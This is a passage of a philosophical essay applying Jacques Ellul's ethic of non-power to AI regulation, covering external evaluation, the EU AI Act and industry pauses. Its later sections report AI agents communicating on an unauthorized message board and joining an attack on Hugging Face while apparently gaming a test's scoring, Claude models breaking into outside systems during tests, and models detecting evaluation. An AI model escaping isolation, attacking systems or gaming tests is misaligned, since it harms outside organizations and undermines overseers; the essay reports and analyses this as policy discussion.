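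Acting on such freedom causes conflict, because a person who declines the efficient course will annoy colleagues and employers. Ellul thought this conflict was healthy because a group without tensions can no longer change, and he feared a society in which everyone had adjusted. Rognon reports a related principle from *The Ethics of Freedom*, that Christians should commit themselves where society does not want them and withdraw where it wants their endorsement.

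Transgression means breaking the rules that people now hold sacred. Ellul writes in *The New Demons* that "it is not technique which subjugates us, but the sacred transferred onto technique." He did not count the campaigns of his time against sexual morality and the traditional family as transgression, because they removed limits, which technique already does. He thought that in a society that treats every limit as temporary, transgression means setting a limit and keeping it.

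### What people would do

Rognon gives modest examples, such as driving more slowly than the car allows, refusing to compete with colleagues, and teaching children to cooperate. Ellul had some evidence for his interest in speed. A note in *The Technological System* cites West German research from 1953 to 1969, which found 37 percent more fatal accidents over the same distance where there was no speed limit. Experts who met in Paris in January 1970 believed that limits could save a thousand lives a year in France, but doubted that the public would accept them. France introduced general limits in 1973 and 1974, along with rules on seat belts, and road deaths fell from their 1972 peak. Drivers who slow down to avoid a fine are not practicing non-power, though a public that keeps a limit it could abolish comes closer to it.

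Ellul's essay gives reason to doubt the private examples, however. He warns that particular choices "no longer have much significance" once technique has become a system, and that only a general change of habits or values would be enough. One slow driver does not change roads, suburbs or the car industry. The examples make more sense as practice, since someone who has never declined a small advantage is unlikely to decline a large one.

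The public example is to leave an innovation alone when its effects are uncertain. As a strict rule this would forbid too much, since Ellul taught that the effects of a technique are never fully foreseeable. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund research on in vitro fertilization, partly because nobody knew whether the children would be healthy. The researchers found other funding, the first child was born in 1978, and millions of healthy children have followed. Ellul would need to say how much uncertainty is too much and which harms count most. His standard of love and life may guide a person's conscience, but two decent people could apply it to the same embryo and disagree.

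Ellul's longest treatment is *Theology and Technique*, subtitled *Toward an Ethic of Non-Power*, which appeared in French in 2014 and in English in 2024. Accounts differ on how much of it he finished. Rognon writes that Ellul completed the book but did not manage to publish it. The English edition (Ellul, Gill and colleagues, 2024) is described as an incomplete volume drafted in the 1970s. According to the description, a team including three of Ellul's children worked from his outline, combining his published pieces with unpublished essays and notes. The second account is more specific and probably more reliable. Ellul's working habits may explain part of the disagreement. In his introduction to Ellul's *Les sources de l'éthique chrétienne* (2018), Rognon says that Ellul wrote straight through a book and returned later to fill gaps and add notes, so a draft could have an ending and still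 be unfinished. Rognon also says there that *Theology and Technique* contains practical proposals of a kind Ellul seldom made.

### Rivals

Ellul's own account of competition raises the most awkward objection to non-power. If people must match a more efficient rival or lose, those who practice non-power will lose, and those who ignore it will shape the future.

Ellul has a consistent reply for a single believer, which is to accept the loss. Jesus also lost in the ordinary sense. But a head of government or a company manager decides for other people, who may not have agreed to lose. Ellul's distrust of the state kept him from working out an ethic for such leaders, and he thought few people would welcome his own ethic because the spirit of power was too deep in human nature.

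A more practical reply is that restraint is not always a serious disadvantage. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet government signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly built a far larger program, but it gained little, partly because the United States still had nuclear weapons. Ellul might not have called Nixon's decision non-power, since Nixon's advisers had calculated that the weapons were of little use. The case still shows that the objection, though serious where the thing given up would decide the contest, is weak where rivals gain little by cheating.

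### Unbelievers

Readers who do not share Ellul's faith may see no reason to imitate Jesus. Marques-Rollison presents *The Ethics of Freedom* as an invitation to Christians and non-Christians alike. He also quotes Ellul's distinction in *Ethics of Holiness* between a morality, which is a set of ready-made rules, and an ethics, which is a path that people make as they walk it. On this view, non-power's failure to bind unbelievers is not a defect, because Ellul did not offer it as a rule that binds anyone. But a law must bind people, so non-power cannot become public policy without becoming such a rule.

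Others have reached similar conclusions without his theology. Bernard Charbonneau, Ellul's closest friend and an agnostic, wrote a manifesto with him in 1935 that called for an "ascetic city" where everyone would have enough to live modestly. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) for restraint out of duty to future generations. Advocates of degrowth, who want rich countries to produce and consume less, claim Ellul as a forerunner. *A Ética do não-poder de Jacques Ellul* (Ferraz, 2024) compares non-power with the environmental teaching of Pope Francis, a link to Christian thought outside Ellul's Protestantism.

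Rognon objects that the degrowth writers lose the inner logic of Ellul's thought when they drop his faith, and reports that Ellul considered freedom in Christ the only true freedom. That view is hard to reconcile with inviting everyone to practise non-power. Many unbelievers do choose not to use capacities they have. Ellul's view of freedom implies that they lack the support that would keep them from giving in, but that support is unnecessary if they hold out as well as believers do.

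### Results

In *Theology and Technique* Ellul says that non-power is not efficient, and that for this reason it is the only path truly critical of the technical system. In *What I Believe* (1987) he says that "only non-power has a chance to save the world". The second statement seems to recommend non-power for its results, which he blamed Gandhi's followers for doing.

Both statements can be true. A method is efficient if it yields more for the effort than the alternatives do, but a course of action can be slow, difficult and unlikely to succeed and still be the only one with any chance. Trying hard for a good result can also prevent it, as with falling asleep. Ellul could hold that restraint might save the world only if enough people practiced it for its own sake, since those who practiced it for the results would stop when the results were disappointing.

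Ellul's view of history also means that a believer can act well without expecting to succeed. Gervais (2012), in *Temporalité et transcendance dans la pensée de Jacques Ellul*, argues that Ellul rejected the idea that human progress is built into history and left history's origin and purpose to God, which gave more value to what people do in the present.

But Ellul would have gone on recommending non-power even if someone had proved that it could not save the world, because he thought it right. Saving the world is the reason most likely to persuade a reader who does not share his faith. Yet someone who adopts restraint in order to survive is still judging it by results, and has good reason to drop it once a more efficient way to survive comes along.

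## Whether the argument holds for the regulation of AI

Writers who apply Ellul to AI tend to begin by arguing that control has already been lost. Heystee says that society is already out of control, meaning that it runs counter to human purposes "with no obvious possibility" of returning to them. He is replying to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, and groups such as the Center for AI Safety, who warn that a very capable AI system might one day pursue its own ends and outwit anyone who tried to stop it. Heystee does not call society rogue, because a rogue system is at odds with the people around it, whereas technique trains people to want what it can supply, so they cooperate.

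Heystee argues that Bostrom and the others look for a particular machine that somebody could confine or switch off, but the drive for efficiency is not located in any one machine. He says they also assume that people can take the good parts of AI and leave the bad. To reject this assumption, he relies on Ellul's claim that the atomic bomb had to come before nuclear power, which the history of reactors contradicts. If technique has shaped what people want, a society that gives them what they want does not obviously run counter to their purposes. Heystee's definition therefore needs a standard of human purposes that technique has not shaped, and he does not supply one.

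Gabriel Azaïs, in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, calls the prospect of a conscious or all-powerful machine a myth that hides what is already happening. He argues that people who expect technique to become independent when machines become conscious will not notice that it already is, for example in software that manages warehouses, trades shares and sorts job applicants. He borrows Ellul's observation that frightening fiction reassures its audience, because real technology looks nothing like the story and so seems acceptable. He also sees a contradiction in "alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend, because engineers make the systems more autonomous and then surround them with rules. In his view, moratoriums and European and American laws serve only to fit AI into society.

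Azaïs may be right about how the myth works, but a belief can be useful to an industry and also true. His argument that talk of dangerous machines distracts people from warehouses and hiring software doesn't depend on the machines being harmless, and he doesn't show that they are.

### Two ways of losing control

In 2023 Heystee wrote that no particular machine had yet defied people in a significant way. But in August 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had communicated on an unauthorized message board that July. It also reported that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

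Other incidents are less clear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into the systems of real outside organizations during security tests. People made the first mistake, because the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access when a faulty setup had connected them to the open internet.

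Ellul's theory does not cover machines that act against their operators. In a passage that Azaïs quotes in a note, Ellul looks for technique's independent movement in its unplanned growth, "not in an 'uprising of the robots'". The machines in his books do what engineers built them to do. His factory manager picks the method with the highest output because the owners want output. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI did not want its agents to break into another company. One could still see a likeness to automatism in the attack, since METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, and they seem to have treated the score as the only thing that mattered.

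The remedies differ too. Engineers could contain every such agent without making society any less devoted to efficiency. Both problems arise when competition leads a company to run systems that it cannot yet contain. Ellul's argument applies then, because it concerns whether anyone outside the company could make it stop running them.

### Reviewing a company from outside

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month lapse in the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

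METR then reviewed parts of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

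In November METR had far more access, but readers saw less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR kept the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

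The redactions mattered because the public and private accounts differed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but nobody who read it alone could have known how close the estimate was to 2.

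Ellul would have expected much of this. He thought that citizens could never get complete and honest information on a technical question, and here the company withheld it because of its rivals. The judges are specialists from the same small world as the company's staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, citing its own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. A bank cannot dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic, Gyges objects, can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR.

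Yet calculation has not replaced judgment here. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Somebody therefore has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. The company now decides, but a legislature could give that power to someone else. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements that oversee AI or could serve as models for overseeing it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized more than 1,250 AI medical devices and can order changes to them or take them off the market. Britain's AI Security Institute tests much more capable models, but it cannot demand access to them or block a release. The FDA gets its powers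 from statute, while the institute was created by a ministerial decision. Rost concedes that his cases cannot separate the effect of weak law from that of the greater difficulty of judging more capable systems, and that he made all the ratings himself.

Outside review also had some effect without legal force. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts to share with METR. On November 10, five days after METR's November reviews, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it attributed this to what it expected of future models. Anthropic's search for further break-ins also bears on Ellul's argument, because the people checking the models depended on one of them. An automated search of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, more than human staff could have read, and Anthropic had Claude review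 them.

### A law that waits for its standards

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose among job applicants, include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. Legislators left the detail to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, and a company that follows their standards is presumed to comply.

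The standards came late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other guidance. The duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists, and by August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. Rost treats the deferral as settled and gives late 2027 as the final deadline, so in December 2026 companies are still waiting for the main duties to begin. Governments were also slow, and by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both of the national authorities that the Act requires.

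The European Union's regulation of AI is a good illustration of Ellul's reply to people who say that parliament can choose the ends and leave the means to experts. The European Parliament chose fairness, transparency and human oversight. Technical committees are turning these into specifications, and their pace has affected when the law takes effect. Rost complains that the committees lack the Parliament's democratic mandate. Azimi, in *Through the Lens of Jacques Ellul*, sees a similar pattern in the courts. In his view, they adopt digital filing and prediction tools because the infrastructure exists, and only afterwards ask whether the tools make justice fairer.

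However, the delay was not a technical necessity. A company can comply with the Act without a European standard, although it then has to work out for itself how to prove compliance. Legislators could have let the duties begin on time and accepted the extra cost and confusion. They chose to spare companies, and Rost reports that American pressure for deregulation had influenced European priorities. This was a political decision in favor of industry, so criticizing it is different from arguing, as Ellul does, that politics cannot steer technique.

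The Act also contains bans, which took effect in February 2025 without waiting for any standard. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use it for certain kinds of social scoring. Azaïs's claim that such laws only integrate AI does not fit these bans. They are only modest evidence against Ellul, because European firms lose little by obeying them.

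### Pauses and competitors

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now has no live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

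OpenAI stopped training these models for eleven days so that it could continue safely, and it resumed when its containment had improved. The pause resembles non-power in that the company chose not to do something it could do, but it had not given up training the models. The Asilomar moratorium was similar and also ended in better containment. Ellul would have seen OpenAI's pause as a case of one technique requiring another, especially because AI models now help to test the containment of AI models.

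The rule against live internet access comes closer to non-power than the pause did. If the rule makes the models less useful or slower to train and OpenAI keeps it anyway, the company will be leaving a capacity unused to its own disadvantage. Ellul would still want to know whether OpenAI kept the rule because it was right or because another break-in would hurt the company more than the rule does. A regulator has less reason to care about OpenAI's motive than about its freedom to drop the rule at any time.

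Heystee predicted that the forces behind AI would not respond to calls for a pause. By September 2026, some of the people in charge were making such calls themselves. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and that several researchers and industry leaders wanted to slow AI development soon. Amodei was one of them. Ellul thought that technicians treated morality as a private matter, but these technicians did not. Yet Amodei's company, Anthropic, was speeding up, as AP (2026) reported in November based on METR's assessment. Much of that acceleration came before his appeal, so it isn't evidence that he was insincere, but it shows how far a company can be from slowing down even when its chief executive says the industry should.

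A company that slows down alone faces the objection about rivals that applies to non-power generally. An agreement among all the companies would answer it, but American competition law makes such an agreement risky. AP reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on the 18th, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

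Ellul listed the breaking up of trusts among the ways states once restrained private technique. In this suit, plaintiffs are using the same body of law against people who want restraint. This partly supports his view that institutions come to serve efficiency. But the suit's claims are still allegations, and American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even regulation that reduces competition. Congress wrote the competition laws and could write an exception. If companies cannot agree to slow down because a statute forbids it, then politics is setting the pace of development, although not in the direction Amodei wanted.

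### Voters and a proposed ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would ban AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use.

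Two months after the bill appeared, Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the news site Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly, groups that favored safety rules did well, and strong legislation became much more likely. Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

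The election fits *The Political Illusion* in some respects. Candidates campaigned more on effects of AI that voters already feel (job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots) than on what companies should build next. The new department would also have to hire people who can recognize a precursor trait in a model, and they would probably come from the companies or from groups like METR. Ellul's point that the state becomes technical to control technique would apply to the department from its first day.

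But Ellul also held that public opinion tends to side with the technicians, and the industry-funded groups could not win it over. Voters did not need to understand machine learning, just as Austrians in 1978 did not need to understand reactor physics. The bill's sponsors proposed to forbid something, which requires less of the public than steering it would. All this is evidence that the public demands limits, but Ellul's claim was that the state could not meet such demands, not that people would never make them. The election cannot settle whether he was right until Congress passes a limit and somebody tries to evade it.

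### What would count against Ellul

Using AI systems to speed up AI research is a technical requirement that people can identify in advance, so it allows a fair test of Ellul's claim. The capability is already within reach, since METR thought that most of Anthropic's acceleration probably came from it. A developer that gave it up would also lose a noticeable advantage. In November, Casar called a ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

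Ellul claims that governments lose when they defy a technical requirement. There would be strong evidence against this claim if Congress passed such a limit, companies obeyed it while developers in another country did not, and it lasted ten years even though American models fell behind. A duty that begins only when the standards are ready would not count against the claim, and neither would a pause that ends when containment improves or a ban on something that hardly anyone wants to do, such as human cloning.

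Such a limit might also be hard to verify. Azimi contrasts nuclear weapons, which remain under state control and treaties, with AI tools, which people can copy across borders and run privately. Rost adds that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas AI testers can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. A limit on what companies do, such as how much computing power they give to automated research, might be easier to inspect than a limit on what their models can do.

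The evidence would favor Ellul most strongly if a government lifted a limit on AI because a rival had pulled ahead, even though inspectors could check the limit and companies obeyed it. If a limit failed because nobody could tell who was cheating, that would show a weakness in inspection, which better inspectors might fix.
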